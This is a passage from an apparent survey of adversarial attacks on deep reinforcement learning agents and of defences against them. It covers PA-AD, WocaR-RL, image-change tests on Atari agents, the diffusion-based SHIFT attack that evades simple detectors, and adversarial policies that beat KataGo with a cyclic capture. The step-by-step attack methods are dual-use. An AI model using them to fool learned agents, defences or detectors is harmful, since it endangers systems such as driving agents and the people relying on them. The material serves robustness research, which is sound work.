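If the agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, the director instead picks a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues proved that at least one worst-case attack always uses the full budget. With later steps fixed, the expected return is an average of the action values weighted by their probabilities, so if a small shift in some direction lowers it, a larger shift in the same direction lowers it further.

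In theory, the best director gives the worst attack, but training may not find that director. The guarantee also doesn't hold for agents with stochastic policies, because the actor then solves a simplified version of its problem. PA-AD needs access to the agent's network, which ATLA's attacker does not, but developers training their own agent already have it.

The difference was largest on Atari games. These are the average returns of ordinary DQN agents, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1:

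| Game | Budget ε | Natural | FGSM | ATLA's attacker | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| Road Runner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 94 | 19 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |

ATLA's attacker had as many training steps as PA-AD but learned to do little harm. The perturbation budget for Pong is about a twentieth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so an attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the computer rather than the picture on the screen.

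Sun and colleagues suggest that DQN agents are more fragile than image classifiers partly because of their training objective. Cross-entropy loss falls as a classifier widens the gap between the right class and the others, whereas DQN is trained only to estimate each action's value accurately, and those values may be close together. In a small test with similar networks and a perturbation budget of 0.005, PGD could force a Pong agent to take a randomly chosen target action every time, but could force a CIFAR-10 classifier to give a randomly chosen wrong label only 15% of the time.

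Their analysis also connects attacks on observations with attacks on actions. Both replace the agent's policy with another, so a director trained for one kind of attack could also be used for the other. But a false observation can only cause actions that the network produces for some observation in the perturbation set, while an attack on the motors can cause actions that the network would never choose there. An attacker with access to both could use whichever does more damage at each step, and a smoother network would protect only against the false observations. Sun and colleagues left training against such combined attacks to future work.

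### Which gains survived the stronger attack

Sun and colleagues attacked the earlier robust robots again and trained a new kind of agent, PA-ATLA, by using PA-AD as the attacker in ATLA's loop. Each cell gives the return under ATLA's attacker, then under PA-AD. The ATLA agents have both memory and the penalty:

| Robot | SA-PPO | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 / 856 | 1,772 / 1,232 | 1,529 / 2,521 |
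| Walker2d | 2,908 / 1,042 | 3,663 / 1,224 | 3,450 / 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 / 2,512 | 5,058 / 2,576 | 4,872 / 3,840 |
| Ant | 2,511 / −1,296 | 3,765 / 220 | 3,694 / 2,986 |

Much of ATLA's advantage over SA-PPO disappeared. Its lead fell from 2,030 points to 64 on HalfCheetah and from 755 to 182 on Walker2d. On Ant, it still did much better than SA-PPO but kept only 4% of its natural return. ATLA had apparently prepared its agents more for one kind of attacker than for the worst case.

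PA-ATLA has a similar problem on Hopper, where the older attacker did more damage than the one used in training. Even so, PA-ATLA's lowest return was higher than ATLA's on every robot. All three methods also did somewhat better than ordinary PPO, whose lowest returns were 160 on Hopper, 804 on Walker2d, −660 on HalfCheetah and −2,580 on Ant.

Robust Atari agents varied more in how much their scores fell under attack. With a budget of 1/255, PA-AD did no measurable harm to SA-DQN in Bank Heist, where over 98% of that agent's actions have certificates. In Road Runner, it lowered SA-DQN's score from 46,440 to 38,652. At 3/255 in Road Runner, a RADIAL-DQN agent scored 39,102 without an attack, 9,808 under 30-step PGD and 1,366 under PA-AD. The score of a RADIAL agent trained with A3C fell from 30,854 to 29,768.

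Sun and colleagues also compared training methods in Bank Heist with A2C, a close relative of A3C. With perturbations limited to 3/255, PA-AD reduced an ordinary agent's return from 1,228 to 284. Adversarial training with an FGSM attack, the simple kind that had failed for Zhang and colleagues' DQN agents, raised the return under attack to 521 but lowered the natural return to 948. The return under attack was 644 for an agent trained with the SA penalty and 757 for a PA-ATLA agent.

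Training one PA-AD attacker for 2 million steps on one of the smaller robots took about 1.4 to 1.5 hours on a single graphics card. ATLA's attacker took 1.8 to 1.9 hours on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. On Ant, with 5 million steps, PA-AD took 3.8 hours and ATLA took 4.9. At ATLA's rates, training the 100 or more attackers that Zhang and colleagues used to test each agent would take more than a week on one card.

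### Worst-case values without an attacker

Liang and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Sun's, removed the attacker from training altogether. Their method, WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), trains a second critic to estimate what the agent would earn if an attacker did its worst at every later step:

$$\underline Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\min_{a'\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')}\underline Q(s',a')\Big]$$

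A_adv(s′) is the set of actions that some allowed perturbation could make the agent take in state s′. Liang and colleagues proved that, for a policy that doesn't randomise, the solution of this equation is exactly the worst-case value. The critic can learn from runs the agent has already made, because the attack takes place only in the calculation.

On the narrow bridge, A_adv includes both walking forward and stepping off. The worst-case value is therefore −10 for the narrow bridge and still 8 for the wide one. If the agent ranks its actions by ordinary value plus κ times worst-case value, the narrow bridge scores 10 − 10κ and the wide one 8 + 8κ, so the agent switches to the wide bridge once κ exceeds one ninth. Liang and colleagues raised κ gradually during training, to 0.5 for Ant and 0.8 for the other robots.

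The exact set of actions an attack could cause, A_adv, is too hard to find for a large network. Bounds on the network's output give a larger set that is certain to contain A_adv. This set may include actions that no attack could cause, so the critic's target errs on the low side. For their PPO agents, however, Liang and colleagues' appendix describes finding the bounds with PGD. PGD is a search and can miss reachable actions, so the estimate may be too high.

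WocaR-RL also uses a smoothness penalty, but weights it in each state by the gap between the best and worst action values. For the cleaning robot, the gap is about 0.5 with a full battery and almost 15 with a half-full one, so a change of action would count 28 times as much at half charge as at full charge. In Pong, the weight is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle.

Liang and colleagues tested their robots under random noise, MAD, Robust Sarsa, ATLA's attacker and PA-AD. Each cell gives the natural return, then the lowest return under attack:

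| Robot | RADIAL-PPO | PA-ATLA | WocaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,740 / 1,439 | 3,449 / 1,529 | 3,616 / 2,390 |
| Walker2d | 5,251 / 1,395 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 4,156 / 2,722 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,724 / 2,674 | 6,289 / 3,840 | 6,032 / 4,269 |
| Ant | 5,076 / 1,544 | 5,469 / 2,986 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

WocaR-PPO had the highest return under attack on all four robots, although it was trained without an attacker. It took half as long to train as the best earlier method on the first three robots and 32% less time on Ant. On Walker2d, WocaR's agent walked with its body lowered, while PA-ATLA's hopped on one leg, which Liang and colleagues interpreted as a possible sign of overfitting to its attacker.

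On Atari games, WocaR-DQN trained for 18 hours, about as long as RADIAL-DQN and half as long as SA-DQN. At a budget of 3/255, PA-AD still did great damage in most games:

| Game | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / 18.7 | 21.0 / 13.2 | 21.0 / 19.7 |
| Freeway | 30.0 / 9.5 | 33.1 / 10.8 | 31.2 / 12.3 |
| Bank Heist | 1,245 / 489 | 1,178 / 508 | 1,220 / 754 |
| Road Runner | 44,638 / 5,516 | 44,675 / 1,290 | 44,156 / 8,239 |

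Liang and colleagues report that PA-AD, with perturbations limited to 1/255, lowered SA-DQN's return in Freeway from 30.0 to 20.1. This conflicts with the 2020 results, in which every action of the SA-DQN Freeway agent was certified against perturbations of that size, so the agents or the test settings must have differed. In Bank Heist, Liang and colleagues measured a drop from 1,245 to 1,054, but Sun and colleagues, who attacked the original SA-DQN agents, found no such loss.

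### One critic for both players

Training against a learned attacker roughly doubles the number of environment steps, because each player needs its own runs. Nakanishi and colleagues note that this kind of training had also been limited to algorithms without a replay buffer, such as PPO. A replay buffer is a problem because the attacker learns to exploit one fixed agent, while the runs in the buffer come from many earlier versions of that agent.

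Their method, *virtual alternative training*, uses the fact that whatever the agent loses, the attacker gains. If the agent has a critic Q that estimates its return under continued attack, the value to the attacker of showing ŝ in state s is

$$-\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,Q(s,a)$$

Nakanishi and colleagues proved that each player's value function is the negative of the other's, so the attacker needs no critic or runs of its own. They built their method on soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous actions that learns from a replay buffer.

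They also soften the attack by penalizing the attacker, with weight α, for departing from a base distribution such as a uniform choice over the perturbation set. If this penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and we leave out the algorithm's separate bonus for random actions, the best attacker shows each false observation with probability proportional to exp(−q/α), where q is the agent's expected return after seeing it.

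If one observation leads to a return of 2 and another to a return of 1, an attacker with α = 1 shows the lower-return observation 73% of the time. With α = 0.1 it almost always shows that one, and with a very large α it shows both about equally often. The trainer can therefore use α to choose any level of pessimism between random noise and the worst case.

### Errors that drift

All these attackers can change the perturbation completely at every step, but a real sensor fault usually persists or changes slowly. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, study attackers whose perturbations are linked over time.

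For example, a position reading might be wrong by up to 0.15 in either direction, while the error can change by only 0.01 per step, so the error needs at least 30 steps to go from one extreme to the other. An agent with memory can average out errors that jump back and forth, but a bias that lasts for 30 steps would also skew the average.

The learned-attacker lemma needs a small extension here. The changes available at one step depend on the previous perturbation, so the attacker's state must include that perturbation as well as the true state of the environment. The agent sees neither directly, so Liang and colleagues treat the problem as a partially observable zero-sum game. Their method, GRAD, looks for an approximate equilibrium of this game. They report that it was more robust than earlier methods on continuous control tasks, with both linked and independent perturbations.

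Linking perturbations across time steps only removes options from the attacker, so it cannot make the true worst case worse. An agent that could withstand every sequence of independent perturbations within the budget would also withstand every slow drift. Trained agents have no such guarantee, because they have trained against only the attacks that arose in training, and an attacker that can change its perturbations abruptly may rarely produce a slow drift.

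### The price of caution

Training against a constant attack can make an agent give up return it could safely have earned. In the valley, the agent trained this way always takes the wide bridge and earns 8. If an attacker is present in a share q of its runs, the narrow bridge has an expected return of 10 − 20q, which exceeds 8 when q is below 10%.

The agent can keep several policies and choose among them as it sees how well each does, rather than commit to one in advance. Liu and colleagues proposed a defence of this kind in 2024. A simple version for the valley is to use the narrow bridge until the first fall and the wide one from then on. Over 100 runs without an attacker, this rule earns 1,000, compared with 800 for always taking the wide bridge. If an attacker is always present, it earns −10 once and 8 in each of the other 99 runs, for a total of 782. It never does more than 18 points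 worse than always taking the wide bridge, no matter when the attacker strikes. But it never returns to the narrow bridge, even if the attacks stop, and it doesn't help if the first fall destroys the robot.

Trainers can also use *reward-preserving* attacks, which limit the attacker by the return the agent can still achieve rather than by ε alone. The cleaning robot, for example, learns never to clean if its gauge reports a half-full battery as full more than one time in nine. If the trainer caps that share at 4.5%, the sensible policy still earns about half of its natural return of 5.26, so the robot has a reason to clean. To set such a cap, the trainer has to estimate the return the agent could achieve under each strength of attack, which is itself a reinforcement learning problem.

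## Robustly trained Atari agents under ordinary image changes

Most of the attacks on Atari agents described so far change each pixel by a few brightness levels at most. Real images can also change in other ways, such as when a camera tilts, the picture brightens or compression blurs fine detail. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested whether agents trained to resist pixel attacks also cope with these changes. The test is fair because, according to *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), SA-DQN's developers claimed certified robustness to natural noise as well as to attacks.

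### Six changes that need no access to the agent

Anyone can brighten or tilt a frame without knowing anything about the agent's network. Korkmaz used these settings in the two games that include robustly trained agents:

| Change | Effect | BankHeist | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | Multiplies each pixel by α and adds β | α = 1.2, β = 40 | α = 1.7, β = 40 |
| Blur | Replaces each pixel with the median of a square around it | 5 × 5 pixels | 3 × 3 pixels |
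| Rotation | Turns the frame about its centre | 1.4° | 3° |
| Shift | Moves the frame along each axis | 1 and 1 pixels | 2 and 1 pixels |
| Perspective | Moves the corners of the frame | At most 1 pixel | At most 3 pixels |

Korkmaz also added the blocky artefacts that appear when compression discards fine detail.

These changes are far larger than the ones the robust agents trained on. If β is in brightness levels from 0 to 255, as its size suggests, a Pong pixel with a brightness of 100 becomes 1.7 × 100 + 40 = 210. During training, SA-DQN and RADIAL penalise changes in the agent's choice of action under small perturbations, usually of at most one level per pixel.

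### Perceptual distance and impact

Korkmaz argues that ordinary changes can be harder to notice than adversarial ones, and measures this with a perceptual distance called LPIPS. It passes the original frame s and the altered frame ŝ through a network trained to recognise images, then compares the network's internal signals:

$$P(s,\hat s)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert w_l\odot\big(y^l_{hw}-\hat y^l_{hw}\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

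Here y and ŷ are the rescaled signals for the two frames at position (h, w) of layer l, H and W are the layer's height and width, and w_l is a fixed set of weights. Identical frames have a distance of zero.

For comparison, Korkmaz used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the agent's action. In Pong, the attacked frame was at a distance of 0.61 from the original, while the distances for ordinary changes ranged from 0.01 for perspective to 0.25 for compression. Across five games and six ordinary changes, the changed frame was closer to the original than the attacked frame was in 27 of 30 cases.

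People may notice a change even when the distance is low. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) show example frames and argue that people can easily see a three-degree rotation in Pong.

Korkmaz measures damage with an impact score:

$$I=\frac{\text{clean score}-\text{score under the change}}{\text{clean score}-\text{lowest possible score}}$$

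An impact of 0 means the agent lost no score, and 1 means its score fell to the minimum. With compression artefacts, the vanilla Pong agent scored −19.4. If its clean score was 21, the impact is (21 + 19.4)/(21 + 21) = 0.962.

### The brightness result and the fixed settings

The central finding comes from varying the strength of the changes. With β anywhere between 3.1 and 20, the adversarially trained agent had an impact close to 1, while the vanilla agent lost almost nothing. Korkmaz's description does not say which game this was, or whether the agent was trained with SA-DDQN or RADIAL. (SA-DDQN is SA-DQN built on double DQN, a variant that reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate action values.)

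The results at the fixed settings look quite different:

| Change | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: vanilla | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| Compression | 0.960 | 1.0 | 0.984 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.992 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.0 |
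| Rotation | 1.0 | 0.992 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.989 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Most of the changes ruined all three agents' scores, so these settings are too strong to rank the agents. The vanilla agent's largest advantage in the table is 0.038, for compression in Pong, or 1.6 points on the game's 42-point range. SA-DDQN's largest advantage is for blur in BankHeist, which barely lowered its score but cut the vanilla agent's by 98%. Blur in Pong also favoured both robust agents over the vanilla one.

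The two sets of results are compatible, since a vanilla agent might tolerate a moderate brightening that ruins a robust agent's performance and still fail when the image is brightened further. But they do not support Korkmaz's broader conclusion that vanilla agents are more robust than adversarially trained ones. The direct comparison covers two games and two training methods, both extensions of DQN. Korkmaz averaged results over ten runs, and two earlier Korkmaz studies averaged over ten episodes. If the ten runs were also episodes played by one trained agent, the error bars leave out the variation between training runs, which can be large.

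Sun and colleagues, a different group from the developers of PA-AD, repeated four of the changes in Pong and Freeway. Under a change of brightness and contrast in Pong, SA-DQN scored 11 and vanilla DQN scored −21, the reverse of Korkmaz's central finding. They do not state the strength of the change, and both scores have a standard deviation of zero, so each may amount to a single game. The Freeway results were mixed:

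| Change in Freeway | Vanilla DQN | SA-DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 23 | 25 |
| Blur | 18 | 27 |
| Rotation by 1° | 26.6 | 21 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | 26 | 24 |

SA-DQN's advantage under blur has appeared in three games, though in Pong it was small in this second test (−20 against −21). For the other changes, the ranking depends on the game and the strength of the change. The evidence supports the conclusion that training against changes of one brightness level gives little general protection against ordinary image changes, and in at least one case it seems to have made an agent more fragile. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the 2023 results as demonstrating that certified adversarial training limits generalisation, but this is a broad conclusion to draw from two games.

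### What lies outside a small ℓ∞ ball

In defence of SA-DQN, its guarantee does not cover rotations. Zhang and colleagues bound the return an attack can remove by how much the agent's behaviour varies within the perturbation set B(s), so the theorem gives no bound for frames outside that set. Even the weakest brightening in Korkmaz's range, 3.1 levels, is about three times the usual perturbation budget.

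Raising the budget would not solve the problem, because an ℓ∞ ball of any size has the wrong shape for this kind of change. Suppose the Pong ball is 150 levels brighter than the background. Moving the frame sideways by one pixel changes some pixels at the edge of the Pong ball by 150 levels. An ℓ∞ ball large enough to contain this shift also lets the attacker change every other pixel by 150 levels, which is enough to erase the Pong ball and leave a frame from which no agent can play.

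Korkmaz objects to the choice of perturbation set. Researchers adopted small ℓ∞ balls partly as a stand-in for changes that people cannot see. If other barely visible changes ruin an agent's performance, the ball is a poor stand-in, even when the robustness guarantee within it is correct.

In RARL, training against forces helped simulated robots handle changes in friction because a force can have the same effect on a robot as friction. But changing each pixel by one brightness level cannot reproduce the effect of tilting the camera.

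### The frequency account

Korkmaz's explanation for the new weakness uses spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with broad patterns at low frequencies and fine detail at high ones. If F(u, v) is the strength of the pattern with frequencies u and v along the two axes, the energy at frequency f is

$$\mathcal E(f)=\sum_{\max\{u,v\}=f}|F(u,v)|^2$$

Adversarial perturbations mostly add energy at high frequencies, while changes in brightness and perspective affect low frequencies. Korkmaz proposes that agents trained only against high-frequency perturbations become more vulnerable to changes at other frequencies.

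An earlier experiment provides some support. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, used the Carlini–Wagner attack to find the smallest perturbations that changed an agent's action, keeping every pixel within 1/255 of its original value. In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the perturbations found for SA-DDQN had more of their energy at low frequencies than those found for vanilla agents.

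This shows where the easiest remaining attack is, but not that the agent has become more sensitive there. Suppose a vanilla agent changes its action under a high-frequency perturbation of size 1 or a low-frequency one of size 3. If training raises the high-frequency threshold to 5 and leaves the low-frequency threshold at 3, the smallest successful attack is now a low-frequency one, even though the agent is no more sensitive to low frequencies than before. A better test would vary the frequency of the perturbations used in training and measure how sensitivity changes in each band.

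The fixed-setting results only partly fit the account. The robust agents often withstood blur, a high-frequency change, better than the standard agents did. But Korkmaz also classes compression, rotation and shifts as high-frequency changes, and the robust agents performed very badly under these.

Korkmaz adds that the attack overcame SA-DDQN's certified defence within the certified budget. A valid certificate for a frame rules out a successful attack within that budget, so the agents cannot have had valid certificates for the frames where the attack succeeded. Certificates depend on how an agent was trained, and Zhang and colleagues' search-trained agents had none.

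The same study also measured how sensitive each agent was to each pixel. Korkmaz set one pixel at a time to zero, noted which action the agent would then choose, and recorded how much lower that action's value was in the original frame than the value of the agent's original choice. In Pong, the vanilla agent's sensitivity was as concentrated as if it were spread evenly over about 2,480 of the frame's 7,056 pixels, compared with about 4 pixels for SA-DDQN. The sensitive pixels were not always relevant to the game. In Freeway, the vanilla agent's were in the area where the agent plays, while SA-DDQN's formed a regular grid. Korkmaz concludes that adversarial training removes some sensitivities and creates others.

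### Directions shared between agents

If robust training removed the weaknesses of ordinary agents, a perturbation designed for an ordinary agent should do little to a robust one. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested this as follows:

1. Pick one random frame from a game played by a vanilla agent and compute a perturbation that changes its action there.
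2. Rescale the perturbation to a fixed overall length, at which random noise does almost no harm.
3. Add the same perturbation to every frame of another episode, another game or another agent's game.

A single perturbation, reused on every frame, was often enough to ruin a whole episode. Within the same game, its impact on vanilla agents was 0.96 in RoadRunner and 1.0 in Pong. In JamesBond, it did much more damage than computing a new perturbation for every frame (0.61 against 0.10). The fixed perturbation kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles. The changing perturbations caused various less harmful errors.

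Perturbations computed on vanilla agents also worked on SA-DDQN:

| SA-DDQN agent's game | Random noise | Perturbation from the same game | Perturbation from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 |
| Pong | 0.019 | 1.0 | 0.659 |
| BankHeist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 |

The scores are averages over ten episodes. The worst score in the formula here is what an agent gets by choosing the worst action in every state.

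Korkmaz concludes that the two kinds of agent share exactly the same sensitive directions and that these come from the games themselves. The experiment shows only that perturbations transfer, not that the directions are identical. It also limited the perturbation's overall length, so individual pixels could change by more than SA-DDQN's budget allows. The results therefore don't contradict SA-DDQN's resistance to attacks within that budget, but they suggest that the agent still has much of the ordinary agent's weakness to attacks just beyond it.

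### Values of the actions an agent rejects

Robust training may also distort what an agent learns about the actions it doesn't choose. Korkmaz cites a 2021 workshop paper, also by Korkmaz, that reports inaccurate and inconsistent action values in adversarially trained agents.

SA-DQN's penalty offers a plausible mechanism. It pushes the preferred action's value above every other action's by a margin, but doesn't keep the other values accurate. Suppose three actions are truly worth 2.0, 1.9 and 1.2, and the margin is 1. If the first action's estimate stays at 2.0, the penalty pushes the other two estimates towards 1.0. The second action would then look no better than the third, and much worse than it really is. The agent would still choose the first action, so its ordinary play would not change. The error would matter if the first action became unavailable, or if someone used the values to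 judge how much return a mistake would lose. Forcing the agent to take its second-ranked action and measuring the lost return would test for this error.

### Frames that change the right answer

A rotated or brightened frame still shows where everything is. Sun and colleagues built an attack called SHIFT that alters the content of the frame, for example by removing a pedestrian from a driving agent's view. It relies on a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps. The attacker first trains this model on ordinary play to predict the next frame from the last four frames and actions, then uses it as follows:

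1. Start from random noise and give the model the recent history.
2. Remove some of the noise, which moves the picture towards a plausible next frame.
3. Adjust the picture to lower Q(s, π(ŝ)), the value in the true state s of the action the agent would take on seeing the picture ŝ.
4. Adjust it again so that an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce ordinary frames, can reproduce it well. This keeps the picture realistic.
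5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the frame is finished.

SHIFT minimises the same Q as Zhang and colleagues' corrected critic attack, but it searches among plausible frames rather than within a small ball around the true frame. It takes five denoising steps and about 0.2 seconds per frame, roughly ten times as long as PGD. The attacker needs the agent's policy and action values and must see the true state throughout, so SHIFT requires much more access than Korkmaz's image changes.

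SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O uses the true history, so its frames stay close to reality apart from a few details, such as an extra car in Freeway that makes the agent wait. SHIFT-I uses the false history that the agent has already seen, so the game the agent sees gradually diverges from the real one, and it may see a clear road when a car is about to hit it.

Sun and colleagues tested both versions against SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN, and against two defences that use diffusion models themselves. DP-DQN is the belief-based method by Sun and Zheng, two members of the same group. DMBP tries to reconstruct the true frame from the observed history before the agent acts. Each cell gives the return under SHIFT-O, then under SHIFT-I, with every frame attacked:

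| Agent | Pong | Freeway | AirSim (driving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no attack | 21.0 | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 1.2 / 12.2 | 9.8 / 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 20.2 / 20.2 | 5.2 / 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 / −21.0 | 10.2 / 15.0 | 0.9 / 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 / −21.0 | 21.8 / 10.6 | 18.8 / 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 / −20.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

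Sun and colleagues claim that SHIFT breaks all known defences and lowers returns by more than 50%. This holds in Pong, but in Freeway, SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN scored only about 43% and 41% below the vanilla agent's clean score. The comparison is rough because the tables give a clean score only for vanilla DQN. Some of the low AirSim returns may come from defended agents that drove badly even without an attack.

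Older attacks harmed the diffusion-based defences much less. In Freeway, DP-DQN had a return of 29.0 under PGD with a budget of 15/255 and 27.2 under a one-degree rotation. SHIFT-O's frames were also much closer to the true ones, with a perceptual distance of 0.0008, compared with 0.035 for the rotation and 0.167 for PGD.

An agent fooled by SHIFT fails for a different reason than one that collapses under brightening. When the pedestrian is missing from the picture, braking is no longer the best response to what the agent sees, and a human driver relying on the same picture would make the same mistake. Li and colleagues' intrinsic model excludes such attacks because they change the best action. Smoothing the network cannot restore the missing information, so the agent needs memory or another sensor. A single true frame can reveal that SHIFT-I has been showing the agent an imaginary game,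 and an object's sudden disappearance can reveal SHIFT-O. But simple detectors that looked for unusual changes between consecutive Freeway frames did not flag either version.

### Training on a wider set of changes

Image classifiers also fail on kinds of changes they weren't trained on, as Dai and colleagues showed in tests of defended models. Engstrom, Mądry and colleagues reported in 2018 that rotating and translating an image was enough to fool a classifier.

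For agents, the most direct remedy is to include the expected changes in training. With its diffusion model trained only on clean Pong frames, DMBP scored 20 under mild blur and mild brightness changes, and 14.6 under a one-degree rotation. After Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the model on randomly rotated and shifted frames, DMBP scored 20 under the three-degree rotation at which all of Korkmaz's Pong agents had failed, and 18.8 under the shift of two pixels along one axis and one along the other.

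These random changes widen the set of conditions the model trains on, but no attacker chooses the worst of them, so this is data augmentation rather than a minimax game. The test used the same two kinds of change as the fine-tuning, so it does not show whether the wider training helps with other kinds.

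## Go programs trained against hostile opponents

An attacker can also be the agent's opponent in a game, limited only by the rules. Researchers call an opponent trained to beat one particular agent an *adversarial policy*.

### Opponents that never stand up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained such opponents for simulated robots that compete in pairs. Another group had trained the robots under attack, the *victims*, by self-play. Each victim had practised against earlier versions of its opponent for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze a victim and trained an adversary against it with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The adversary could play the victim freely but had no access to its network.

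In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games. The adversarial blocker won 86%, though it never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell without touching it. Adversarial goalkeepers in a penalty shoot-out also stayed on the ground, yet they did better than normal goalkeepers against the median kicker.

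In sumo, a wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring. It won 88% of games against one victim, which fell while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims it won only 62% and 45%, less than the best normal opponents. It did even worse when both wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary with fewer joints has fewer ways to influence what its victim observes. But four legs also make a robot harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't show whether having fewer joints caused the worse results.

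### Hiding the opponent from the victim

To find out whether the adversary won through what the victim saw, Gleave and colleagues hid it. They replaced the opponent's joint positions in the runner's observation with fixed values from a typical starting pose:

| Blocker | Wins against a runner that sees it | Wins against a runner that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

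The runner needs to see a normal blocker to get past it, but does far better against the adversary when the adversary is hidden from it. The adversary therefore wins by confusing the runner rather than obstructing it. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so odd behaviour alone was not enough to win.

The adversary changes the real state of the game into one that the runner handles badly. The runner sees its opponent's true position, so this is not an observation attack in the SA-MDP sense.

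Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against the adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But the retrained runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. A runner trained against both opponents lost less of that ability, though the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack, new adversaries beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original runner. The new adversaries instead won by lying where the runner would trip over them, so retraining may have removed the confusion and left a more ordinary physical weakness.

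### A frozen Go program

The robots played worse than people would, so lack of skill might explain their weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this explanation on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

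KataGo's neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. Before moving, the program uses these estimates to search possible continuations, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches. KataGo learned by self-play, training its network to predict the moves this search preferred and the winners of its games.

The attacker in Wang and colleagues' experiments could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. KataGo itself stayed fixed. They trained the adversary as follows:

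1. Start with a network that has random weights.
2. Play games against the frozen KataGo. The adversary also searches ahead, but uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. Train the adversary's network only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.
4. When it wins often enough, switch to a later version of KataGo or let KataGo search more.

To save time, the adversary's search models KataGo as playing directly from its network, without searching. This underestimates KataGo's strength, but simulating its full search at every step would multiply the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

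The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo did no search. The adversary left a few stones inside KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass. It then passed too, which ended the game before KataGo had removed those stones, so the territory did not count. Human players would usually agree that such stones were lost, and some people objected that KataGo was only following human custom. Wang and colleagues replied that they had turned off KataGo's human-style features and used rules it had trained on. They then barred KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

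### The ring that KataGo does not defend

Repeating the attack against the patched program produced a stronger adversary. This adversary places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround them with a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save its ring by capturing the small group, as an amateur player would, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the last empty point beside the ring and captures the entire ring, which usually decides the game.

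KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, then the estimate often collapses one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal signals on two positions that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring in one of them. The signals were similar up to layer 25 and diverged in a few channels of layer 26, so the error seems to arise in a specific part of the network.

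More search made this *cyclic attack* less reliable but did not stop it:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits, and a search of 10 million visits can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary's win rate against KataGo at 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, so it has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The adversary used 600 visits, and giving it more did not help, so it was not winning by looking further ahead. It also lost to human amateurs.

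### Other programs and human attackers

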